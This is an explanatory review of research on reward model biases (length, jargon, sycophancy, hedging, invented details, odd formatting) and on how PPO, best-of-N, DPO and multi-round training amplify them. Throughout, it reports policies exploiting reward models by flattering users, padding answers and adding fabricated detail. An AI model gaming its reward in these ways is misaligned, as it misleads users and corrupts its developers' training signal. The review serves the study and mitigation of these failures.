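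Sycophancy contributed very little in either dataset. Contrary to the usual account, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs when only the winning answer showed one component of sycophancy, accepting the user's framing without question. This suggests they had not learned a general rule that such answers win. The models were small, and a larger one might be better at detecting whose side an answer takes, though a repeat with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

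### Changing one feature and keeping the rest

This evidence on length and authorship is all correlational, and a longer answer may score higher because it is more complete. Researchers can remove as much of this ambiguity as possible by using counterfactual pairs. They change one feature of an answer, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score changes.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in this way. In one example, the question is about the health benefits of regular exercise. The plain answer is that exercise helps maintain a healthy blood pressure and body weight. The altered version makes the same point with terms like "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis." The reward model scores both answers, and if the altered version scores higher, the pair counts as one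 in which the model favored jargon.

To produce the pair, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes an ordinary answer, rewrites it with more jargon, and then rewrites the jargon-filled version in plain language. The researchers compare the two rewrites. If they compared the jargon version with the original, they would also measure whatever else GPT-4o changes when it rewrites a text, such as smoothing out awkward phrases. Most of those side effects should cancel when both answers are rewrites.

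The method may still change more than one thing at a time. In the paper's example of added length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. It has more information and technical language as well as more words, so a reward model could score it higher for its content rather than its length. The vagueness example has a similar problem because the vague answer is also laid out as a series of labeled points.

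Averaging over many kinds of prompts can also hide a reward model's preferences. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) tested seven formatting features on Skywork-V2-8B, the Llama-based Skywork model from the comparison above. Across a broad mixture of prompts, the model favored only bold text. When the prompts asked for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. That preference could be reasonable, since a person asking for instructions may well want a list.

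### Where reward models and people differ

One objection to this research is that reward models only copy people. If raters prefer long, well-structured and flattering answers, a reward model that favors them is working as intended, and any fault is in the labels. Testing this objection requires people and reward models to judge the same pairs of answers, ideally pairs that differ only in the feature being tested.

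Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with 100 pairs for each feature and four reward models trained on the same preference data. Online workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The questions about vagueness required knowledge of language technology, so three of the researchers judged those, which makes that comparison less independent.

The reward models chose the altered answer in more than 60% of all pairs, but that figure is hard to interpret without the human choices. For example, the reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people did so about as often. The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, so the objection holds up well for both structure and sycophancy.

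The reward models favored length and jargon more than people did. They chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9%. They also favored vague answers far more often than the study's authors did. Each comparison rests on only about 90 usable pairs, but gaps of 26 or 27 points are too large to be due to chance.

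The paper also reports that reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of individual pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the majority votes were unreliable. Three workers judged each pair, and the paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Random votes would average 75%, and the workers averaged 72% for length and 74% for sycophancy. They preferred shorter answers overall but barely agreed about which pairs were the exceptions, so no reward model could have matched their votes closely.

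The preferences in the training data help to explain the gaps. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found that when only one answer used jargon, the labels favored it 54.4% of the time. The reward models' rate of 47.5% is no higher, so they did not exaggerate the preference in their labels. They roughly kept that preference in pairs where jargon had been separated from whatever usually comes with it, whereas people dropped it. In ordinary answers, technical language may often accompany expertise. The result is what one would expect from the example in which raters cared only about correctness and the reward model learned length.

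Reward models favored the structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people judging structure in isolation preferred it about as strongly. The training labels favored the structured answer in only 65.5% of mixed pairs, but this gap need not mean amplification, because isolating a feature can make a preference clearer to people and models alike. Comparing the reward models with the training labels alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about both features, showing an excess for structure and none for jargon.

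A weakness of this test is that its raters were not the people who labeled the training data. The test raters had to give a detailed written reason for each choice, which may have made them less tolerant of padding than someone who votes with a click. Some of the gap for length could therefore come from the difference between careful and hasty raters.

Language models used directly as judges favored sycophantic answers more than the reward models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore introduce a preference for agreement that the raters lack.

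Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also report human and model preferences, but on different material. In human votes from Chatbot Arena, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. They tested reward models on separate pairs that differed in a single formatting pattern. One Bradley–Terry model favored bold text in 95.5% of pairs and emojis in 15%. People did not judge these pairs, so the results show strong preferences in reward models but not whether people share them.

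### Tests against correct answers and model judges

Other tests use problems with known answers, so the results don't depend on taste. A reward model that ranks a wrong answer above a right one has made a mistake, even if people would have made it too. Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models this way. Four were near the top of public rankings, and one was an older model based on DeBERTa.

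The length test used maths problems. It compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 to 180 words, then repeated the comparison with the correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. The hedging test put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer. The sycophancy test added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without it.

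| Reward model | Picks the correct answer at normal length | Picks the correct answer when padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
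| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers at normal length, but it usually favoured the correct one when it was longer. The four newer models often rejected correct answers because they were padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The general claim that reward models favour long answers is therefore out of date, at least for padding in maths. The Llama-based Skywork model's scores still rise with length across the varied answers in a standard benchmark, but longer answers there may be better.

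All five models penalised hedging. They also tended to score a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, although the Allen Institute's model did the reverse on one of the four question sets. Human raters are known to penalise uncertainty too, and to favour answers that side with the user, so the reward models may have learned both preferences from the labels. These tests show that the scores are wrong, but they include no human choices for comparison, so they cannot show that reward models are worse than the people who trained them.

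Every reward model's accuracy depended on the position of the correct option in at least some of the tests. This effect is harder to attribute to raters' taste, because a rater who knows which option is correct has no reason to reject it for being listed last.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the writing of particular language models. They measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of ten different language models and correlated this with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers interpret this as rewarding familiar style. But they did not control for quality, and an answer that resembles a better model's writing may be better. The close match between users' and reward models' rankings in PRISM is a reason for caution about their interpretation.

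The studies above all began with a list of suspected features. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model look at high- and low-scoring answers, propose features that might explain the scores, and revise the most promising ones over several rounds. Three other language models then created counterfactual pairs by adding and removing each feature. The researchers counted a feature as a bias if the reward model gave answers with it higher scores on average but Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred answers without it. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test on Skywork-V2-8B, 10 met both conditions with statistical significance.

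The oddest feature the search found was triple spacing between words, which raised the score of answers about political opinions. The search reached it from an answer that contained a typo, but spelling mistakes and repeated words lowered the score, so the model does not reward sloppiness in general. It is hard to see why raters would have wanted the extra spaces. Their effect may be an accident of training, on inputs about which the data contained no information.

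The reward model also favored invented content, which is more serious. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of that size in a single pair gives the fabricated version a 93% chance of winning. Claude preferred the fabricated version only 16% of the time. Raters who didn't check whether the event was real might also have preferred the detailed answer, so this result also doesn't show how much of the bias came from the reward model rather than the labels.

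With a model as the judge, the search can only find features that the reward model scores highly and the judge rates poorly. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 shares the bias toward agreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in earlier judges, the search would miss sycophancy. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human choices for part of its filter. It keeps a candidate bias only if the reward model contradicted a person's choice on the original pair and its scores responded as predicted to counterfactual edits in both directions. One person's choice is a noisy standard, but the requirement excludes pairs on which the reward model agreed with the rater.

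## How optimisation turns a reward gap into changed behaviour

A biased reward model affects users only when a developer trains a policy against its scores or uses them to pick answers. The size of the effect depends on the bias, the optimisation strength, and how often the reference policy already showed the feature. The same reward gap can therefore leave a policy almost unchanged or make the feature appear in most of its answers.

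Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship for the exact optimum described earlier, which reweights the reference policy's answers by exp(r/β).

### The change in frequency is a covariance

Take one prompt and let g(y) equal 1 if answer y has the feature and 0 if it lacks it. The reference policy shows the feature with frequency p, the average of g over its answers. Write w(y) = exp(r(x, y)/β) for the weight that training gives an answer. The trained policy then shows the feature with frequency

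E_ref[g · w] / E_ref[w]

where E_ref means an average over the reference policy's answers. Subtracting p gives the change:

change = (E_ref[g · w] − E_ref[g] · E_ref[w]) / E_ref[w] = Cov_ref(g, w) / E_ref[w]

The numerator is the covariance between the feature and the exponentiated reward. The denominator is always positive, so the feature becomes more frequent exactly when answers that have it get larger weights, on average, than answers that lack it. Call those two average weights m₁ and m₀. The formula becomes

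change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Suppose again that 30% of the reference policy's answers about the Great Wall agree with the user. Every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correction scores 0, so the reward gap is 0.5. At strength 1/β = 1, m₁ is 1.65 and m₀ is 1. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.21 × 0.65 / 1.19, or about 11 percentage points, to 41%. At strength 4, m₁ is 7.39 and the share reaches 76%.

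Under weak optimisation, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula reduces to

change ≈ (1/β) · p(1 − p) · reward gap

The sign of the reward gap then determines the direction of the drift. At strength 1, this shortcut predicts a rise of 10.5 points in the example, close to the exact 11.4. At strength 10, it predicts an impossible rise of 105 points, so it is unreliable for strong optimisation.

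### How much the starting frequency protects

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the reference policy shows the feature half the time, and it approaches zero when the policy nearly always or nearly never shows it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification. That holds for weak optimisation. Here is the share of agreeing answers after training with the same reward gap of 0.5:

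| Share before training | Strength 1 | Strength 4 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99.3% |

At a given optimisation strength, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting rate. A policy that initially agrees in one answer out of a hundred barely changes at strength 1, but agrees most of the time at strength 10. A lower starting probability delays the drift, but only a probability of exactly zero prevents it. Any later training round would start from the higher rate of agreement.

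### An answer's other features come with it

The idealised formula compares the policy before and after training. A real run gets there through many small updates, and Shapira and colleagues' appendix contains the corresponding result. If 1/β rises slightly, a feature's frequency changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the current policy. For a single answer, that rate is

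π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − average reward of the current policy's answers)

Optimisation makes answers that score above the current average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO estimate this change from sampled answers. When an answer scores well, they raise the probability of the whole answer, including its length, opening compliment and layout, because a single score doesn't separate the effects of each part.

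A feature can therefore spread without earning any reward. Suppose that 40% of the agreeing answers about the wall contain an emoji, against 10% of the corrections, and that the reward model gives no reward for emojis. At the start, 19% of all answers have one. When the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 76%, the share with an emoji rises to 33%. The same can happen with a desirable feature, such as detail, which usually comes with length. An increase in emojis after training is only weak evidence that the reward model rewards them, and testing this would require counterfactual pairs.

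The average reward also rises as training proceeds. In the example, agreeing answers start 0.35 above the average but are only 0.12 above it once they make up 76% of the total. They keep some advantage as long as any corrections remain, so the drift stops only when the penalty halts it or the run ends.

### Rare answers with very high scores

Strong optimization favors the highest-scoring answers, even if they are rare. Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this moves the model toward correcting users, even though agreement earns more reward on average. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 98% of corrections score 0 and the other 2% score 4, perhaps because they explain the facts unusually well. The average correction then scores 0.08, so the reward gap is 0.92 in favor of agreement.

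If 30% of the reference answers agree, agreement rises to 39% at strength 0.5. It then falls to 36% at strength 1 and 5% at strength 2, because the few excellent corrections now receive most of the weight. The result is less welcome if the two groups' rewards are swapped. Agreement then has a negative reward gap and falls to 25% at strength 1, but it rises to 78% at strength 2.

A small or even negative average gap does not rule out amplification. Reward models make strange errors on unusual inputs, such as the high scores that Wang and colleagues found for invented details and triple spacing. An error on one answer in a thousand hardly affects the average, but a strongly optimised policy may produce that kind of answer routinely.

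### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N leads to a similar formula. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than y. The chance that one particular draw is y and beats the other N − 1 draws is π_ref(y|x) · U(y)^(N−1), if ties are negligible. Any of the N draws could be the winner, so the probability of returning y is N times that, and

change = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

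This describes exactly what the sampling procedure does, whereas the earlier formula describes a policy that PPO only approximates.

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N answers, however small its lead. In the wall example, any agreeing answer outscores any correction, so the result is a correction only if all N draws are corrections. Agreement therefore rises from 30% with one draw to 51% with two, 76% with four and 99.7% with sixteen, and these rates would be the same if the reward gap were 0.005.

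In practice, the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap. If both have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average gap is still 0.5, an agreeing answer outscores a correction in 64% of mixed pairs. The better of two draws then agrees only 36% of the time. For N = 2, the share of answers with the feature changes by 2p(1 − p)(q − ½), where q is the share of mixed pairs in which the answer with the feature scores higher. The effect of weak training with a KL penalty depends on the average gap instead, so it can move the same policy in the opposite direction from best-of-two selection.

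### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one only in mixed pairs. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing answer across these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the choices correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the score difference for each pair equals its log-odds, so this average equals the reward gap. For instance, if every mixed pair has the same odds, a gap of 0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time.

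When the odds differ between pairs, the share of wins no longer determines the average reward gap. Suppose three quarters of the agreeing answers beat a correction 80% of the time, and the other quarter are so badly written that they lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 60% of the mixed comparisons. The log-odds of winning are 1.39 for the good answers and −4.60 for the bad ones, and their weighted average is −0.11. The reward model therefore scores agreement lower on average, even though raters usually chose it.

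Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement can have a negative gap at any win rate below 100%, but the preferences this requires soon become absurd as the win rate rises. For agreement to win 90% of comparisons and still have a negative gap, some agreeing answers would have to lose by odds of more than a billion billion to one. The exception is realistic only when the overall preference is mild, as it often is in labels.

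Agreement can also rise when the gap is negative. In the 60% example, agreement falls only when the optimisation strength is below about 0.03. At strength 1, agreement rises from 30% to 56%, because training discards the badly written agreeing answers and keeps the ones raters liked. Under ordinary optimisation, the raters' habit of choosing agreement therefore predicts the policy's behaviour better than the gap does.

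Labels predict the reward gap even less reliably when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, yet the best Bradley–Terry fit has a reward gap of −0.07. They also prove that the gap stays positive if the average log-odds exceed a margin that grows with the fitting error. This margin is hard to meet. If all choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average log-odds favor agreement by 0.41, the guarantee no longer holds once the average error reaches 4 percentage points.

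### How often agreement scored higher

The theory predicts what follows from a reward gap, but not how common gaps are. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

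Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The rate was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Most prompts therefore had no positive gap, and on these the theory predicts that training would make the policy correct the user more often.

The 30 to 40% could be too high as a measure of sycophancy. Agreeing answers were generated under an instruction not to hint that the user might be wrong. This probably made them sound more assured, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not control for length or tone. Some of their prompts also seem to contain no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and in one of three randomly chosen examples the user asks for the model's favourite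 color and suggests blue.

They next tested whether the measured gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different policy, an open Llama 3 model that had not yet had preference training. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the others. Some agreement was almost guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the answers. But the test also showed that a gap measured on answers written on request carried over to another model's ordinary answers.

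A PPO-trained version of that Llama model was also more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO. This result fits the theory but is not a strong test of it, because it compares only one pair of public models, and they differ by a whole training run rather than by the reward gap alone.

Overall sycophancy can rise even when most prompts have no positive gap. Suppose 35 prompts in 100 have a gap of +0.5, the other 65 have a gap of −0.5, and the policy starts by agreeing 30% of the time on every prompt. At strength 1, the overall rate falls to 28%. At strength 4 it is back to 30%, and under very strong optimisation it approaches 35%, because the policy agrees almost always on the 35 prompts with a positive gap and almost never on the rest.

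The rise is larger if the policy is uncertain on the same prompts where the reward model favors agreement. If its sycophancy rate starts at 50% on those 35 prompts and 2% on the other 65, strength 4 raises the overall rate from 19% to 31%, because there was almost no sycophancy to remove on the 65. This overlap is plausible because the policy and reward model are both language models and the same questions may be hard for both, but the experiments didn't test for it. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, though they did not test it.

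### Length as the main source of reward gains

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied length at this step in an influential earlier paper, *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers with human labels, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues with machine-generated preferences.

To see how much of the reward increase came from length, researchers sorted answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band has little to do with length.

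| Dataset | Share of training pairs in which the longer answer won | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for longer answers, but its policy's answers grew the most in length. Its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score, at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The labels alone were therefore a poor predictor of how far the policy would drift.

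The 2% figure is unreliable because PPO lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few length bands contained both old and new answers. With three times the KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow. A gain that comes with length can also include a gain in content.

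Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models preferred these answers to the untrained policy's in 56% of comparisons for WebGPT, 59% for Stack and 64% for RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, the policies had learned almost nothing useful from the preference data beyond length.

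Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges themselves liked long answers, but training for length must also have changed something else. Picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained policy gave a win rate of only 48% on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policy. They suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and left more descriptive writing as the easier way to make answers longer. Removing the penalty did lower the win rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. If this explanation is right, descriptive detail spread because it came with length, much like the emojis in the earlier example.

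Their standard β was 0.04, which gives an optimisation strength (1/β) of 25. At that setting, a score difference of 0.1 multiplies the ideal policy's odds between two answers by about 12. Tripling β reduced the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens but left the RLCD answers about as long as before. The heavier penalty limited how far the WebGPT policy moved, but length still accounted for more than 80% of the reward gain on both datasets.

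These proportions do not apply to current models. The WebGPT reward model ranked only 61.5% of test pairs correctly, and the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested often rejected correct answers because of padding. Singhal and colleagues' results are better evidence of how a policy can exploit a simple feature than of how much length matters today.

### Length bias that appears outside the training data

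DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and, in its standard form, trains only on existing answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO still lengthened answers. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred dialogue answers averaged 80 tokens and the rejected ones 76, and for summaries the averages were 38 and 35. The DPO policies' answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Lower values of β, which mean stronger optimisation, produced longer answers.

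The implicit reward, β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained policy generated. Park and colleagues conclude from this that the length bias comes from extrapolation. The training data hardly constrains the scores of very long answers, and the policy shifts towards producing them.

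Part of that correlation may be an artefact of the formula. The implicit reward is a sum of one term per token. When the policy generates the text itself, those terms are positive on average, because it tends to pick tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the reference policy does. Longer answers would then have a higher total even if the policy had no preference for length. This doesn't affect the finding that the answers doubled in length, but it makes the 30 to 46% figure less informative about the cause.

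Answers also lengthened early in training, almost doubling in length on the dialogue data after a tenth of the first pass through it. The win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence continued to rise. Park and colleagues suspect that the policy had exploited GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features.

Held-out preference pairs would not reveal this bias, so a developer has to test the policy's new answers. Park and colleagues studied one model size and two datasets, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

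### When more reward stops meaning better answers

Researchers need to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation to find the point at which training becomes harmful, but human judgments are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. The gold model labelled 100,000 response pairs, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

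The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Under the best-of-N formula, the improvement peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, the improvement declines more slowly after its peak and is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence there. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula with N up to 1,000, then confirmed its prediction for N up to 60,000.

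Gao and colleagues found that using a larger reward model, or training it on more comparisons, raised the gold reward that a policy could reach. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. NVIDIA's engineers, by contrast, saw larger policies exploit reward models more. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so their result may not extend to much larger ones.

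Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, and they compare the penalty's effect to stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on the training settings. It suggests that a penalty reduces drift mainly by limiting optimisation, which also gives up some of the real improvement.

A surface bias doesn't necessarily make answers worse. Suppose the learned reward is true quality plus an unrelated bonus for length, both normally distributed with the same variance. Gao and colleagues' analysis implies that half of every gain in learned reward is then a gain in true quality, so answers keep improving as they get longer. Quality can fall only if the errors behave differently at the extremes, for example if extra length adds useful detail at first but only repetition later. Gao and colleagues did observe a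 decline, so simple independent noise can't be the whole explanation.

The gold model is still a reward model. If it overvalues length and the smaller models learn this from its labels, it will score the resulting drift towards longer answers as an improvement. The experiment can detect only the errors that the smaller models add, so it probably understates how far over-optimisation moves behaviour away from what careful people would want.

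Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the reference policy, the true gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. The reasoning resembles that for choosing the best of many random draws. The KL limit restricts how selective the policy can be, and M comparisons can identify a good answer only among those that raters have seen. The best of n draws from a bell curve improves with the square root of log n, so returns diminish quickly.

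If the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from 10,000 to 100 million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%. K should also grow only in proportion to log M, because optimising harder than the data supports risks over-optimisation. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

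The theory behind the formula treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise between answers, which is how rules such as "longer is better" spread. The theory from Aouad and colleagues therefore describes how much improvement a given amount of data can support, but does not predict which surface features a policy will pick up.

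## What happens over several training rounds

The calculations so far cover a single training round. A developer who runs another has to decide which of four things to carry over from the first: the policy's weights, the reference policy, the preference data and the reward model.

Between training rounds, teams often update the starting weights and the reference policy together. The KL penalty measures how far the trained policy departs from the reference. Of the two, only the reference affects the idealised optimum, because the formula for the best policy doesn't include the starting weights. A real run usually stops before it reaches that optimum, so a policy that starts from last round's weights can keep behaviour it learned in that round, even when the penalty is still measured from the original model.

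### The log-odds rise by the same amount each round

Suppose the developer keeps the same reward model and makes each trained policy the reference for the next round. The first round multiplies the original policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second round does the same to the result:

π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

After t rounds the exponent is t · r/β. If every answer with a feature outscores every answer without it by the same gap, then

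log-odds after t rounds = original log-odds + t · gap/β

In the Great Wall example, 30% of answers agree at the start, the reward gap is 0.5 and the strength 1/β is 1. The log-odds of agreement start at −0.85 and rise by 0.5 a round, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 41%, 54%, 66%, 76% and 84% over five rounds. If the developer instead starts each round from the original model and also uses it as the reference, agreement is 41% after every round.

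Four rounds at strength 1 give 76%, the same as one round at strength 4 in the earlier table. In general, t rounds with penalty β have the same optimum as a single round with penalty β/t. A developer can choose a cautious penalty every time and still be optimising ten times as hard after ten rounds, because each round's penalty is based only on the distance from the previous policy.

The size of the gap determines how fast the feature spreads, but not how far. A gap of 0.05 takes ten times as many rounds as a gap of 0.5, and agreement approaches 100% in both cases. So if nothing else changes, even a mild bias in the labels, like the 57% of choices that the length rule reproduced, can still lead to an extreme result.

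Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, also cover the cases in between, where the reference is a mixture of the latest policy and the original one. They mix the two geometrically, which amounts to averaging log-odds. If the latest policy has weight α in the mixture and the reward gap is constant,

new log-odds = α · latest log-odds + (1 − α) · original log-odds + gap/β

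Here is the share of agreeing answers in the example for four values of α:

| After round | α = 1 (reference fully carried over) | α = 0.8 | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (original reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 54% | 51% | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 66% | 59% | 51% | 41% |
| 5 | 84% | 70% | 53% | 41% |
| Eventually | 100% | 84% | 54% | 41% |

When α is below 1, the log-odds level off at gap/(β(1 − α)) above their original value. At α = 0.8, the total drift in log-odds is therefore five times that of one round.

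Chen and colleagues say the choice of original reference model has little effect on the eventual outcome. Under the recursion, this holds only when gap/(β(1 − α)) is large. At α = 0.8, agreement settles at 84% if that model agreed 30% of the time, but at 11% if it agreed 1% of the time.

The constant gap is also a strong assumption, even with a frozen reward model, because training changes which agreeing answers and which corrections the policy gives. In the earlier example, agreement usually scored higher, but a few excellent corrections scored highest of all. With strength 0.5 in each round and a carried-over reference, agreement rises from 30% to 39% in the first round, then falls to 36%, 18% and 5% as the policy gives more of the excellent corrections. A developer who looked only at the first round would wrongly predict that agreement would keep rising.

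### When the policy's own answers fill the comparisons

In most multi-round training, the new preference pairs contain answers from the latest policy, so that policy's habits affect both the next reward and the next reference policy.

Chen and colleagues study this with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method related to DPO. IPO scores an answer by its average win rate against answers from a sampling pool, whereas Bradley–Terry methods use log-odds. When there are only two kinds of answer, the gap between their scores doesn't depend on the proportions in the pool. For example, if raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 60% of the time, the agreeing answer's average win rate is 10 percentage points higher than the correction's.

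With three kinds of answer, the mix in the pool can change the training signal. Suppose raters choose a long answer over a medium one 60% of the time, and choose either of them over gibberish 99% of the time. In a pool with equal amounts of each, the long answer's average win rate is 6.7 percentage points above the medium one's. Once training has removed the gibberish, the difference is 10 points. The raters' preferences are the same, but the training signal in favour of length is now 50% larger. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions on the preferences, a pool with more of the top-ranked answers makes the trained policy separate those answers more sharply.

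The result does not hold for every method. Chen and colleagues also prove that DPO, with unlimited data, gives the same policy for every sampling pool if and only if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Real choices don't, so the policy probably depends somewhat on the pool, but how much has to be measured.

In their analysis, training over many rounds can go wrong in two ways. The first is collapse, which occurs when raters' preferences form a consistent ranking and an answer's advantage over lower-ranked answers does not shrink as the gap in rank grows. If the reference is fully carried over, the policy ends up giving only the top-ranked answer. If the reference is partly refreshed, the policy keeps some probability on every answer, but very little on any except the top-ranked one when the optimisation strength is large relative to 1 − α.

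Their update rule suggests that collapse comes mainly from the reference, though they also blame heavy use of the latest policy's answers in comparisons. Even if every comparison uses a fixed pool, the answer that does best against that pool has a constant advantage, which accumulates when the reference is carried over from round to round. Comparisons with the latest policy's answers can speed up collapse but aren't necessary for it.

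The second bad outcome is oscillation, which requires circular preferences. Suppose raters prefer brief answers to detailed ones, detailed to friendly, and friendly to brief, each by 60 to 40. No kind is best overall, so the policy can keep shifting toward whichever kind beats the one it currently gives most. If all comparisons use the policy's own answers, the balanced policy becomes unstable at strengths above about 17 with the original reference and above about 7.5 at α = 0.9. With a fully carried-over reference, it is unstable at any strength. A feature such as length would then rise in some rounds and fall in others.

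Chen and colleagues also show that the policy converges for any preferences if α plus a term that grows with both the optimisation strength and the share of comparisons from the latest policy is below 1. This condition is conservative, and in the three-way example with α = 0.9 it guarantees stability only up to a strength of about 1.2. A policy can converge without staying close to the original. In the α = 0.8 column of the table, it converges at 84%.

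A test of the theory on human data used prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, each with four answers, to build one preference matrix per prompt. After filtering, 4,924 matrices had a consistent ranking and 118 had a cycle. The update rule then ran for 3,000 rounds. A higher α or stronger optimisation drove the policy close to a single answer on the ranked prompts and produced larger swings on the cyclic ones.

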